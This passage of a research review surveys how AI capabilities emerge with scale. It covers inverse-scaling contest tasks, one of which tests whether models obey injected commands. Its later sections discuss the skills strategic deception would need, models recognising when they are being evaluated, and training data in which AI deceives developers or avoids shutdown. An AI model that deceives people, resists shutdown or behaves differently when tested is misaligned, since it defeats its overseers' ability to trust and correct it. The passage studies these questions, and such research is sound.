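A similar gap appeared with photographs of faces. The model never learned to produce a woman wearing a hat from an ordinary prompt in 2 million steps, but changing its internal representation produced such images from about 500,000 steps. A test that used only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model lacked the capability. (The researchers describe this as a difference between competence and performance, terms from cognitive science.)

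In the experiments with circles, the hidden onset came at about the same step in every run, and most of the variation between seeds appeared afterward. If language models behaved the same way, forecasts of the hidden onset could be much more precise than forecasts of the visible one. But this pattern doesn't seem to hold for copying a repeated sequence. Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models that couldn't yet do this mostly lacked the necessary attention patterns, so prompting alone doesn't explain their differences in onset.

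### Success as a product of skills

The arithmetic that makes a four-token answer seem to appear suddenly also applies to a task that needs several skills. If a task needs all four of a set of independent skills, and the success rate of each rises from 50% to 90%, the task's success rate rises from 6% to 66%.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, turn this into a simple model of onset. Suppose a network needs $n$ skills and has a probability $p$ of acquiring each one at any training step. It never loses a skill, and learning one doesn't affect the others. The probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

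$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

For $p = 0.001$, this gives the following onsets:

| Skills needed | Steps until $P$ is 10% | Steps until $P$ is 50% | Steps until $P$ is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 690 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 830 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 3,200 | 5,000 |

More skills delay the onset only modestly, because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of $n$. They also make the change look more abrupt. With one skill, reaching 90% takes about 22 times as many steps as reaching 10%, while with 16 skills it takes only 2.5 times as many.

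Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models on four of the eight combinations of two shapes, two colors and two sizes. The models learned these four first. Around the 20th pass through the data, they began to produce the three combinations that differed from a training example in one respect. The last combination, a small blue triangle, differed from the closest training example in two respects and appeared around the 40th pass.

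However, the late onset of the small blue triangle doesn't provide much evidence for the product formula. The model already handled shape and size fairly well and was slowest to learn color, so the combination appeared at about the time the model learned color. A skill that depends on several quanta would likewise appear at about the time the last of them is learned. In a less controlled test with photographs of faces, a new combination even appeared before some of the combinations in the training data. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between men and women in the images.

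The jump also depends on requiring all three properties to be correct. When the researchers added the scores for shape, color and size instead of multiplying them, progress looked smooth. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo started the same dispute about jumps in language models. Lubana and colleagues reply that a smooth measure can hide what matters in a task. The right answer to $10 + 11$ is 21, so 22 and 11 are each wrong by one in a single digit. A measure that averages the error per digit scores them equally, even though 22 is much closer to the correct sum.

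The product formula is still useful for forecasting, because the component skills may be measurable before the full behavior appears. It's also fairly tolerant of errors in the skill estimates. If each of four skills works 84% of the time, the task succeeds half the time. A forecaster who estimated 80% for each skill would predict 41%.

Dependence between the skills can cause a much larger error. If four skills each work on the same half of the inputs, the task succeeds 50% of the time instead of the 6% the formula gives. The formula would then forecast the onset too late. Some dependence is quite likely in practice, since an unusually long or confusing question would probably make every step harder. A forecaster who misses a component would multiply too few numbers and expect success too early.

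### Progress before the loss falls

If the components of a skill form gradually, they may be detectable inside a network before its loss improves. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for such components in transformers trained on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search. On six of the tasks, the loss hardly improved over a wide range of training compute and then fell rapidly, to nearly zero in the case of 16-bit addition.

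Naidu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the intermediate results of standard algorithms from the networks' activations. One such result is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column's sum is too large for one digit. The probes could detect the carry for the early digits while the loss was still flat. The researchers call such results quiet features, because the network has learned them without its answers noticeably improving.

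Erasing the carry from a network that had mastered 16-bit addition raised its loss from less than one billionth to about 0.03, while erasing a random direction in the activations had almost no effect. Erasing another quiet feature, the next digit of the first number, had no effect at 16 bits but a large one at 32 bits. Many quiet features became harder to detect in the networks trained with the most compute, perhaps because those networks represented the information differently.

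So the networks make internal progress that the loss doesn't show, and some of what they learn is necessary for the final skill. But Naidu and colleagues didn't try to predict when the loss would fall, and they knew what to look for because each task has a standard algorithm. Even then, the features didn't always appear in the order of the algorithm's steps, so a forecaster couldn't simply check for one step after another.

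*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) tries to forecast when induction heads appear, though their mechanism is already well known. It uses a formula from the physics of nucleation, the process by which the first droplets or crystals form. It fits one constant to five Pythia models, then uses the same value to predict onset in six others. All six onsets fell within 25% of the prediction, a margin set in advance, with a median error of 5%. A simpler version uses one attention score at step 512, when the models couldn't yet copy. All six of its predictions also fell within the margin, with a median error of 12.8%.

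These are among the most accurate forecasts of onset so far, and unlike most, they came with a fixed margin. But five of the six new models were versions of Pythia trained on text with the duplicates removed, so they were probably very similar to the first five. Howe found that induction began between the same two saved copies at each of the three Pythia sizes he tested, so predicting the average of the earlier onsets might have done nearly as well. Better evidence comes from a model in the OLMo family, which has a different design and training text but gave a constant of 1.244, compared with 1.241 for Pythia. The advance predictions cover only induction, so they don't show that the formula works for other behaviors.

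### Measuring these quantities in ordinary text

A program could build a graph of objects and descriptions from ordinary text by extracting nouns and the adjectives applied to them. But real links are far from random. Suppose "big" appears with 900 of 1,000 objects. Those 900 links alone connect nearly all the objects, even though the formula requires 2,000 links. Yet a model that has learned only these links has learned nothing about which other descriptions fit which objects.

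For language, the useful structure is therefore more likely to be groups of words with many links among themselves and fewer to other groups. Lubana and colleagues point out that in random graphs, the number of links needed to detect such groups scales like the percolation threshold. However, their ten classes shared no properties, whereas a word like "sharp" applies to knives, criticism and musical notes. Someone would have to work out the threshold for overlapping groups with very uneven frequencies and check it on models trained on text with known differences in these links. Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for such structures in Pythia's training checkpoints.

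Brill's graph is harder to build because it links inputs that require the same function, and a program can't read which function an input requires directly from the text. Grouping inputs by how a trained model processes them, as Michaud and colleagues did, would reveal only the functions that model had already learned. Brill gives a reason to expect real data to be near the threshold. Far below it, a model could only memorize, and far above it, the task would depend on too many variables to learn efficiently, so people tend to collect data somewhere in between. This argument about which data people choose is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of any text.

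Concept signal is harder to measure in text than in the experiments with circles, where the researchers knew the process that generated the images and could change the color by any amount. For text, researchers could edit one feature of many passages, such as the tense or the speaker's degree of certainty, and measure how much the best predictions change. This would require a model that has already learned the feature. The method might still help forecast when a smaller or differently trained model will learn it, but not when the feature is one that no existing model has learned.

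The product formula is probably the easiest to try on language models, because it needs only a list of component skills and a test for each. A researcher could measure each skill in small models, extrapolate its success rate, multiply the results and compare the forecast with a larger model's performance. Measuring how often the skills fail on the same questions would show how far they depart from the independence the formula assumes. The extrapolation must also account for skills that get worse as models grow, since a single declining skill can prevent the whole behavior from appearing.

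## Tasks on which larger models do worse

In the quantum model, a larger network has every skill a smaller one has, plus rarer ones that never make a prediction worse, so no behavior should get worse with scale. Michaud and colleagues mentioned an alternative, that scaling changes what networks learn instead of only adding to it, but they left it for later studies of networks' internals.

When the theory appeared in 2023, researchers already knew of many tasks on which larger models do worse. They call this inverse scaling, or U-shaped scaling if performance recovers at even larger sizes.

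Some tasks on which larger models do worse don't count against the theory. When a model learns a popular misconception from web pages, it predicts web pages better but answers a factual question on that topic worse. Its loss improves, as the theory predicts, but the task measures factual accuracy. The theory would have a more serious problem if a model lost a skill that still helped it predict its training text.

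### Eleven tasks from a contest

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that drew 99 submissions. Entrants supplied a dataset and showed how OpenAI's GPT-3 models did on it. The organizers then tested other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, to check that larger models did worse in other series too. They gave prizes to 11 tasks. Human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the intended answers on each, so faulty answer keys don't explain the larger models' worse results.

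In one winner, Memo Trap, the model must give a well-known phrase an unusual ending. A typical prompt is 'Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow'. The options are "heavy" and "fonder", and the model is scored correct if it gives "heavy" the higher probability. Larger models choose "fonder" more often.

In another task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must decide whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt starts with ten solved examples. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses, and the given answer is that he made the wrong decision. Judging by the odds and judging by the outcome give the same answer in all ten examples, but different answers in the final question. There, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he plays and wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average,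 so the right answer is that he shouldn't have played, but many models judge by the outcome.

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- Strong priors: the model follows memorized text instead of the instructions in the prompt, as in Memo Trap.
- Unwanted imitation: the model reproduces mistakes that people often make in its training text.
- Distractor tasks: the model does an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a question as if the word "not" weren't there.
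- Misleading examples: the solved examples in the prompt also fit a simpler rule, as in Hindsight Neglect.

### The same tasks on larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on all 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. By their count, performance followed a U shape on six tasks, falling and then rising with model size. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and one improved at every size.

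| Task | Common wrong answer | Proposed cause | Accuracy (%) at 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Fixes a typo instead of repeating it | Strong prior | 93, 73, 77, 83 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Finishes the famous quote | Strong prior | 55, 34, 31, 40 | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Uses a symbol's normal meaning | Strong prior | 72, 65, 57, 44 | Inverse |
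| Prompt Injection | Obeys a command inside the text | Strong prior | (loss) 0.3, 1.8, 2.2, 1.7 | Inverse |
| Modus Tollens | Rejects a valid inference | Unwanted imitation | 100, 0, 58, 76 | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Continues the pattern | Distractor task | 5, 0, 0, 0 | Inverse |
| NeQA | Ignores the word "not" | Distractor task | 44, 46, 29, 40 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Rounds to decimal places | Distractor task | 41, 38, 27, 60 | U-shaped |
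| Into the Unknown | Picks information already given | Distractor task | 50, 50, 36, 37 | Inverse |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judges the bet by its outcome | Misleading examples | 47, 20, 45, 88 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Copies the latest answer | Misleading examples | 22, 40, 45, 91 | Positive |

The upturns are real but often incomplete. The largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. On three of the six, performance declined only between the two smallest models, which differed in training data as well as size. The smallest was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. On Modus Tollens, the right answer is always "yes", so a change in a model's tendency to answer "yes" could move its score from 100% to zero.

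The proposed causes wouldn't have helped anyone predict which tasks would recover. Performance turned back up on two of the four strong-prior tasks and two of the four distractor tasks.

GPT-4, released in 2023, did well on Into the Unknown, where performance hadn't recovered in PaLM, and almost perfectly on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. On Memo Trap, however, GPT-4 did worse than guessing and worse than every GPT-3 model. These scores show how scaling curves can change direction, but they are too old to show what current models can do.

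The original scores also depend heavily on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example with its reasoning written out, the largest PaLM model's accuracy on NeQA rose from 40% to 89%, and all four models scored above 99% on Modus Tollens. Models that reason before answering would therefore probably do much better on most of these tasks. But on Sig Figs, adding the reasoning to a solved example cut the largest model's accuracy from 73% to 33%. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

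### Getting worse during training

A single model can also get worse at a task as it trains. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested saved copies of eight Pythia models on 12 tasks. Ten came from the contest, and the other two were versions of TruthfulQA, a test on which common misconceptions compete with the right answer. Between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens, the 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell on eight of the tasks. On five of those eight, larger models consistently declined faster across the series.

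Resisting Correction is the hardest case to forecast. Most Pythia models improved at it during training, and the largest was among the best until its accuracy fell relatively suddenly. Nothing in the smaller models' results suggested that this would happen. Pythia has only one run per size here, so the fall could be specific to that run. But Michaelov and Bergen point out that in Anthropic's series, too, only the largest model declined on this task.

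Howe found a more direct exception to the quantum model. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the induction score (the highest prefix-matching score of any head) reached 0.93 after about 2 billion tokens but had dropped to 0.36 by 67 billion, less than a quarter of the way through training. Repetition was just as common in the text as before, so copying should still have lowered the loss, and according to the theory the network should have kept the skill.

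This result comes from one model, and the score covers only its strongest head, so copying may have spread across several weaker heads. The model may also have lost some of its ability to copy as it used more of its capacity for other things. In Liu and colleagues' simulations with more skills than parameters, some skills improved and later got worse in this way. If that happens in language models, a behavior could appear when predicted but be gone by the end of training.

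### A common pattern and a rarer exception

A frequency theory can accommodate U-shaped scaling if a quantum only has to lower the loss on average, because the quantum can then help on most tokens that use it and hurt on a few. Wei and colleagues suggest a similar explanation that doesn't involve frequencies. In their account, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, while larger models can ignore it and do the real task.

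Suppose a task has two options, and a common pattern in the training text points to the wrong one. The pattern helps on one token in a million. A rarer exception, which points to the right option, helps on one token in 100 million. If $\tau$ is 1,000 for both, the formula $D = \tau/p$ gives the following:

| Training tokens | What the model has learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 billion | Neither | 50% |
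| 1 billion to 100 billion | The pattern | 10% |
| Above 100 billion | The pattern and the exception | 90% |

The formula gives only the timing. The 10% and 90% are assumptions about how consistently the model applies each rule. The exception also needs a larger model. Under the quantum model's rule for parameters, a skill 100 times rarer needs about 72 times as many parameters if $\alpha$ is 0.076, or 31 times as many if $\alpha$ is 0.34.

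Gradual learning would make the dip shallower. Let $a$ be the share of the pattern that the model has learned and $b$ the share of the exception. If the exception overrides the pattern whenever the model applies it, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9\,b + (1-b)(0.5 - 0.4\,a)$$

If each share grows as $Dp/(Dp+\tau)$, the lowest accuracy is about 20% instead of 10%. If the exception is only ten times rarer than the pattern, accuracy never falls below about 34%.

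PaLM's scores on Hindsight Neglect (47%, 20%, 45% and 88%) look much like this example. The resemblance isn't strong evidence for the explanation, because one can fit almost any curve with a single dip by choosing the two frequencies and the two accuracy levels after seeing the curve.

To predict both turns, a forecaster would need to know several things before training:

- which common pattern the model will apply to the task, and that it gives the wrong answer
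- how often the training text uses the pattern and the exception
- the value of $\tau$ for each
- whether the exception will override the pattern once the model has learned both
- how consistently the model will apply each one, which sets the depth of the dip and the height of the recovery

The exception's frequency is probably the hardest to measure. For Memo Trap, a program can count how often the training text contains the proverb. But the exception is something like "follow an instruction even if it spoils a familiar phrase", and no search term will match every passage that teaches it. The downturn should therefore be easier to predict than the upturn. There may also be more than two turns. On Modus Tollens, the accuracy of Anthropic's models flipped several times within a single training run.

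### Common positions in board games

Researchers can count exactly how often each position occurs in a board game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) does this for AlphaZero, which trains a neural network on games it plays against itself. On Connect Four, the networks' errors were smallest on the most common positions, even though an exact solver takes the longest on those. So frequency seems to have mattered more than difficulty, which supports the frequency theory outside language.

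Larger networks played better on Connect Four and Pentago, but on Oware and Checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces until one side has none left, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which makes these late positions among the most common. In Connect Four and Pentago, players only add pieces, and the same full board rarely recurs across games.

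The larger Oware networks predicted the outcome better from late positions and worse from early ones. The gain is worth less than the loss, because AlphaZero also searches ahead, and near the end of a game search alone can find the right move. In the largest network, the error on early positions fell and then rose during training, apparently because the network learned the openings and then partly forgot them. Neumann and Gros note that this departs from the quantum model, in which a network never loses more common skills by learning rarer ones.

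They suggest that models are less likely to forget late positions because the outcomes are already settled, whereas the value of an opening changes as the players improve. But the simplest test of this explanation failed, because the decline remained when they removed late turns from the training data. They think turn number may be a poor way to pick out the positions that cause the decline, and they could be right.

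The explanation suggests that someone could predict before training whether large networks will get worse at a new game by working out from its rules whether its endings converge. But Neumann and Gros found the link only after seeing the declines, and two games of each kind are too few to establish it. The explanation also gives no estimate of the network size at which a decline would start.

### Separating easy from hard questions

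In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 language models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and sorted the questions by difficulty. As scale increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends roughly canceled, keeping average accuracy flat, until scores on the easy questions began to rise a second time. At about that point, overall accuracy started to climb.

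Some hard questions contain the kind of trap that the contest was meant to find. One asks which way heat "doesn't" flow under the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models assigned a probability of 18% to the right answer and 29% to the answer that would be right without the negation.

However, part of the pattern could come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo measured difficulty by the average score of all the models below the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply. The smallest models probably guess on nearly every question, so the ranking depends mostly on the somewhat larger ones. If those models share a bias, the questions on which the bias lowers their scores will end up in the hard group. Scores in that group will then dip at those sizes and recover once models lose the bias.

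Wu and Lo forecast accuracy by fitting separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaging them, and converting the result to accuracy. On the three datasets they tested, this method predicted the rise in accuracy better than an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models.

The test was retrospective, because the researchers chose the takeoff point by hand from the full results and then fitted curves only to the scores of models below it. A real forecaster wouldn't know whether the takeoff was near or far away. They also chose the type of curve with the expected shapes in mind. For the hard questions they used a parabola, and a parabola fitted to scores that fall ever more slowly must eventually turn upward, whether or not the models' scores do.

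### Whether anyone predicted a reversal

None of these studies predicted an upturn before someone had seen one. Contest entrants came closest to predicting declines, since the trends they found in GPT-3 mostly held in private models they couldn't test. But anyone who extended those trends to PaLM would have been wrong on seven of the 11 tasks. McKenzie and colleagues say they don't know how to predict the scale at which performance on a task will recover. They do expect larger models to remain more vulnerable to prompt injection unless training teaches them to separate instructions from other text, but they don't give a threshold or a date.

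Researchers could perhaps have predicted at least one decline from a known mechanism. In Pattern Match Suppression, a model must continue a sequence such as A, B, A, B, A so that it ends unexpectedly. The right answer is A, but a model that has learned to copy repeated sequences will choose B. In Anthropic's models, accuracy on this task dropped sharply at around a billion training tokens in all but the smallest model. At about the same point, most of the models got much better at Resisting Correction, which requires copying a sentence, so learning to copy would explain both changes.

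Someone who had read the two tasks and could estimate when induction heads form could have predicted the direction of both changes and roughly when they would happen. The prediction would have been only rough because the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues tracked formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The same reasoning can't be used to estimate when a model will learn to break the pattern on request. The largest PaLM model still got almost every question wrong. It got 24% right when given one solved example, drawn at random for each question, but its accuracy stayed near zero when every question came with the same example.

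## Skills that deception would need

A forecaster could have roughly predicted when the drop on Pattern Match Suppression would occur because it depended on one skill, copying, whose onset researchers had already measured. Strategic deception, or misleading someone to achieve a goal, depends on several skills, and there is much less evidence about when each one appears.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines a model's output as deceptive if it contradicts information the model has and would, if believed, help the model do what its prompt asks. An ordinary factual error doesn't count, because it serves no purpose.

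### The parts and how often text uses them

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, divides the necessary capabilities into perceiving an opportunity to deceive, planning, and carrying out the plan. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists awareness of one's own situation, goal-directed behavior and theory of mind, which is the ability to represent what others believe. A finer division is easier to compare with training text:

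| Part | Text in which it helps prediction | What frequency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling what another person believes | Fiction, gossip, court reports | Early onset |
| Knowing that one is an AI in training or under test | Writing about language models, most of it recent | Depends on when the text was collected |
| Using facts that are absent from the prompt | Nearly all text | Early as a general skill, later for rare facts |
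| Planning over several steps | Strategy guides, game commentary, some fiction | Unclear, since text often records actions without the planning |
| Keeping a false account consistent | Long stories and transcripts in which someone lies | Late |

The right-hand column is guesswork, because uses of these skills are even harder to count than uses of the slope calculation. Lies are common in text, but predicting the next token in a story that contains a lie may not require any of these skills.

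For knowledge about AI training, the forecast depends on when the text was collected. Web pages from 2015 contain nothing about chat assistants built on large language models, while pages from 2025 contain a great deal. Two models trained on the same number of tokens could therefore have very different values of $p$ for the same fact.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a broad keyword filter for writing about AI flagged 9.3% of a 500-billion-token web collection. If one in 10,000 of the flagged tokens depends on knowing how developers train models, and $\tau$ is 1,000, the knowledge should appear after about 110 million tokens. If only one in 10 million does, it should appear after about 110 billion. Nobody knows which fraction is closer to the truth, so the forecast spans a factor of a thousand.

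A false account is hard to keep consistent partly because the original lie may be far back in the text. By Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, with the value they measured on simple stories, a model needs about 58 times as much training text to use context ten times as far away. Having to remember who knows what would presumably delay successful deception further. Deception fails if any necessary skill is missing, so the last skill to appear largely determines when it can succeed.

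### Competence and disposition

These skills are all competences, things a model is able to do, rather than dispositions, which are what it tends to do when nothing forces it. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming*, the documented examples already establish that models can deceive strategically, which leaves the question of when they will.

Frequency theories are mainly about competence. To predict novels well, a model has to be able to continue the lines of both liars and honest characters, and with enough examples of each, it should learn to do so. Which of them it resembles when someone prompts it as an AI assistant probably depends more on the proportions of those examples than on their counts. Doubling the training text brings every threshold in $D = \tau/p$ closer, but it doubles the passages about honest assistants as well as dishonest ones, so there is no obvious reason for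 the model's disposition to change.

Many experiments on deception measure only competence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that some tests give the model a goal it can achieve only by deceiving, and that other researchers deliberately train the model to deceive. Such experiments can show that a model is able to deceive, or that the behavior survives later training, but not that a deceptive goal arose in the model without anyone putting it there.

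### False beliefs

The best-known early evidence on when deceptive abilities appear is Hagendorff's *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2024). Models first answered questions about what a misinformed person believes. They then faced scenarios in which they had a goal and two possible actions, and only the deceptive action achieved the goal. This action was a false recommendation in one version and a false label in the other.

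GPT-2 XL chose the deceptive action 49.6% of the time, as expected from guessing, and a version of GPT-3 did so 62.7% of the time. ChatGPT scored 90% and 98% on the two versions, and GPT-4 scored 98% and 100%. No model could reliably do second-order tasks, which add another layer of beliefs about beliefs. (These models are now several generations old, so the results are useful only as history.)

Hagendorff describes the GPT-3 result as chance level, but that seems to understate it. The reported statistics imply 240 answers per version, so GPT-3 chose the deceptive action in 301 of 480 cases. Guessing would almost never produce that many, unless the questions were so similar that the answers weren't independent. The ability may have been partly present before the apparent jump.

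The four models also differed in more than size. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says it is still unclear whether the leap came from larger models, memorization from larger datasets, or newer training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A comparison that changes all of these at once can't test a theory that relates onset to parameters or tokens.

Scores on the false-belief questions correlated with scores on the deception tasks (0.61 for false recommendations and 0.67 for false labels). This fits the idea that deception requires modeling other people's beliefs, but general improvement in following a story would also produce such a correlation.

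There is less evidence on keeping a false account consistent. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes an experiment by O'Gara (2023) in which models played a game where players try to identify a killer among them. As the killer, GPT-4 escaped detection more often than smaller models did. Winning as the killer requires persuasion as well as a consistent story, so the result doesn't isolate consistency. Evidence that separates the onset of multi-step planning from general improvement is even harder to find.

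### Often used but hard to learn

A forecast based on frequency alone would have put the onset of reasoning about beliefs much earlier than 2023. Suppose such reasoning improves the prediction of one token in 10,000. With $\tau = 1{,}000$, a model should learn it after 10 million tokens, almost at the start of training. If it appears after a trillion tokens instead, the forecast is too early by a factor of 100,000, even with a perfect measurement of the frequency.

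In a January 2026 essay, Michaud objects generally to using frequency to predict when safety-relevant mechanisms will appear, because they may be useful very often and still appear late if they are hard to learn. In Minniti and colleagues' formula, $\kappa/p$, if difficulty $\kappa$ varies far more between skills than frequency $p$ does, counting how often the text uses each skill is little help in predicting the order in which they appear.

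A defender of the frequency theory could reply that simple rules handle most sentences about beliefs. A story that says "Anna still thought the keys were in the drawer" states the false belief, so a model can continue it without tracking what Anna has seen. Full belief tracking might then improve only a tiny fraction of those predictions, so its use frequency would be low.

These two explanations predict different effects from adding stories that require the skill. If the skill is rare, the extra stories should make it appear earlier, roughly in proportion to how many are added. If it is common but hard, they might do little, while training on its components could help greatly, as it did in the composite parity task.

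### Knowing that one is an AI

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its current circumstances. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a test in which a model must respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't, without being told in the prompt which it is.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) distinguishes knowing how people evaluate language models from applying that knowledge to oneself. General knowledge about evaluations helps a model predict articles on the subject. But people wrote most of the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so "I am an AI" is rarely a useful assumption for predicting the next token. It becomes useful when developers add conversations in which an AI assistant is speaking. A forecast based on frequency would therefore place general knowledge in pretraining and much of the self-knowledge in instruction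 tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example requests and responses. Chat transcripts posted on the web would make this division less clear, since they can end up in the pretraining text.

Out-of-context reasoning is the general skill of using facts that are absent from the prompt. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring it in models of increasing size to better foresee when situational awareness would emerge. To their surprise, the language models they tested succeeded at it. The proposal resembles Howe's use of a precursor, but there is no rule for how long the full behavior should take to appear after out-of-context reasoning does.

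*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using situational awareness as a precursor to deception, because methods for detecting deception directly aren't reliable enough. It points to the Situational Awareness Dataset by Laine and colleagues (2024), which includes a test of whether a model can tell an evaluation prompt from one sent by a real user. Howe's experiments suggest that this approach would flag nearly every good assistant, because an honest assistant also needs situational awareness, for instance to tell users that it can't remember their last conversation.

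Situational awareness might also come from reasoning rather than from text about AI. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows a certain kind of training makes systems conform strongly to human preferences, notices that its own outputs do so, and concludes that it probably had that training. The paper calls this *modus ponens*, but it is a guess about the most likely cause, since other kinds of training could have the same effect. A model that reasons well could reach such conclusions from a few general facts. The frequency of detailed descriptions of AI in the training data would then matter little, and the onset of situational awareness would depend on when the model learns to reason. The paper's example illustrates how this could happen but isn't evidence that it does.

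### Evaluation awareness across model sizes

Most measurements of situational awareness across model sizes cover one part of it, evaluation awareness, which is the ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues looked for it inside a 70-billion-parameter model in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). They took the average difference between the model's activations on test-like and ordinary prompts, and used it as a probe to classify other prompts. The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random test-like prompt above a random ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

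Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that the signal grows as a power law in model size and that this makes it possible to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models. But they excluded the Qwen family, which didn't follow the trend, because of concerns that its training data contained test questions. They fitted the curve to all the models in the other four families, three of which contributed only one or two sizes each, and didn't test it on held-out models.

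The choice of score could also exaggerate the trend. They measured the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 and reported the best layer of each model. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to get a high score by luck. The distance also can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must stop fitting at some model size.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement with more sizes per family, including Qwen. He also asked each model directly whether the 400 prompts came from evaluations or real use:

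| Family | Parameters (billions) | Internal signal (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 56, 49, 48, 59, 62, 59 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 77, 61, 51 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 51, 52 |

With 400 prompts, each AUROC has a sampling error of roughly 0.025. Some of Qwen's ups and downs could therefore be noise, but Gemma's decline is much too large for that. The decline occurred even though Manek used the best layer, which should favor larger models. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorized the test prompts.

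The internal signal and the answers often didn't match. The smallest Llama model had the strongest signal, yet it answered at chance level and gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. So whether evaluation awareness has appeared in this model depends on the measure. A probe can also detect a difference that the model doesn't use, such as a formatting pattern that separates the two sets of prompts.

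In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) studied six models, the smallest with a billion parameters. They found that smaller models rely on the format of the prompt to recognize a test, while larger ones often use higher-order reasoning. If the mechanism changes with size, extrapolating from small models' scores means using the growth of one skill to predict another.

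*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that models' ability to recognize evaluations depended more on training than on size. Models with up to 2 billion parameters were near chance. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in parameters raised AUROC by about 0.07, while instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. At that rate, matching the largest gain from instruction tuning would take about 270 times as many parameters. The best model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in an earlier study.

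The effect of instruction tuning is consistent with the expectation that self-knowledge becomes useful when the training data include an assistant's side of the conversation. The effect could also have other explanations, because instruction tuning makes models better at answering almost any question about a text.

The internal distinction seems common at larger sizes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.7 for all six of its models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which combines many kinds of awareness in one score, found that larger and newer models tend to score higher, but scores ranged only from 45.8 to 66.1. Neither paper identifies a size at which awareness appears.

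### Training text about misbehaving AI

Comparisons between existing models can't separate the effect of training text from the effects of other differences between them. Tice and colleagues changed the text directly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. Some models were also trained on synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly, while others were trained on documents in which the AI behaved well.

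To measure the effect, they used 4,174 questions that offer an AI two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the main set of questions but not those in a held-out set. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action:

| Synthetic documents | When added | Synthetic tokens | Main questions (%) | Held-out questions (%) | Main questions after post-training (%) |
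|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0 | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| AI behaves badly | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| AI behaves badly | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67 | 60 | 45 |
| AI behaves badly | An extra billion tokens at the end | 0.5 billion | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| AI behaves well | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9 | 6 | 13 |
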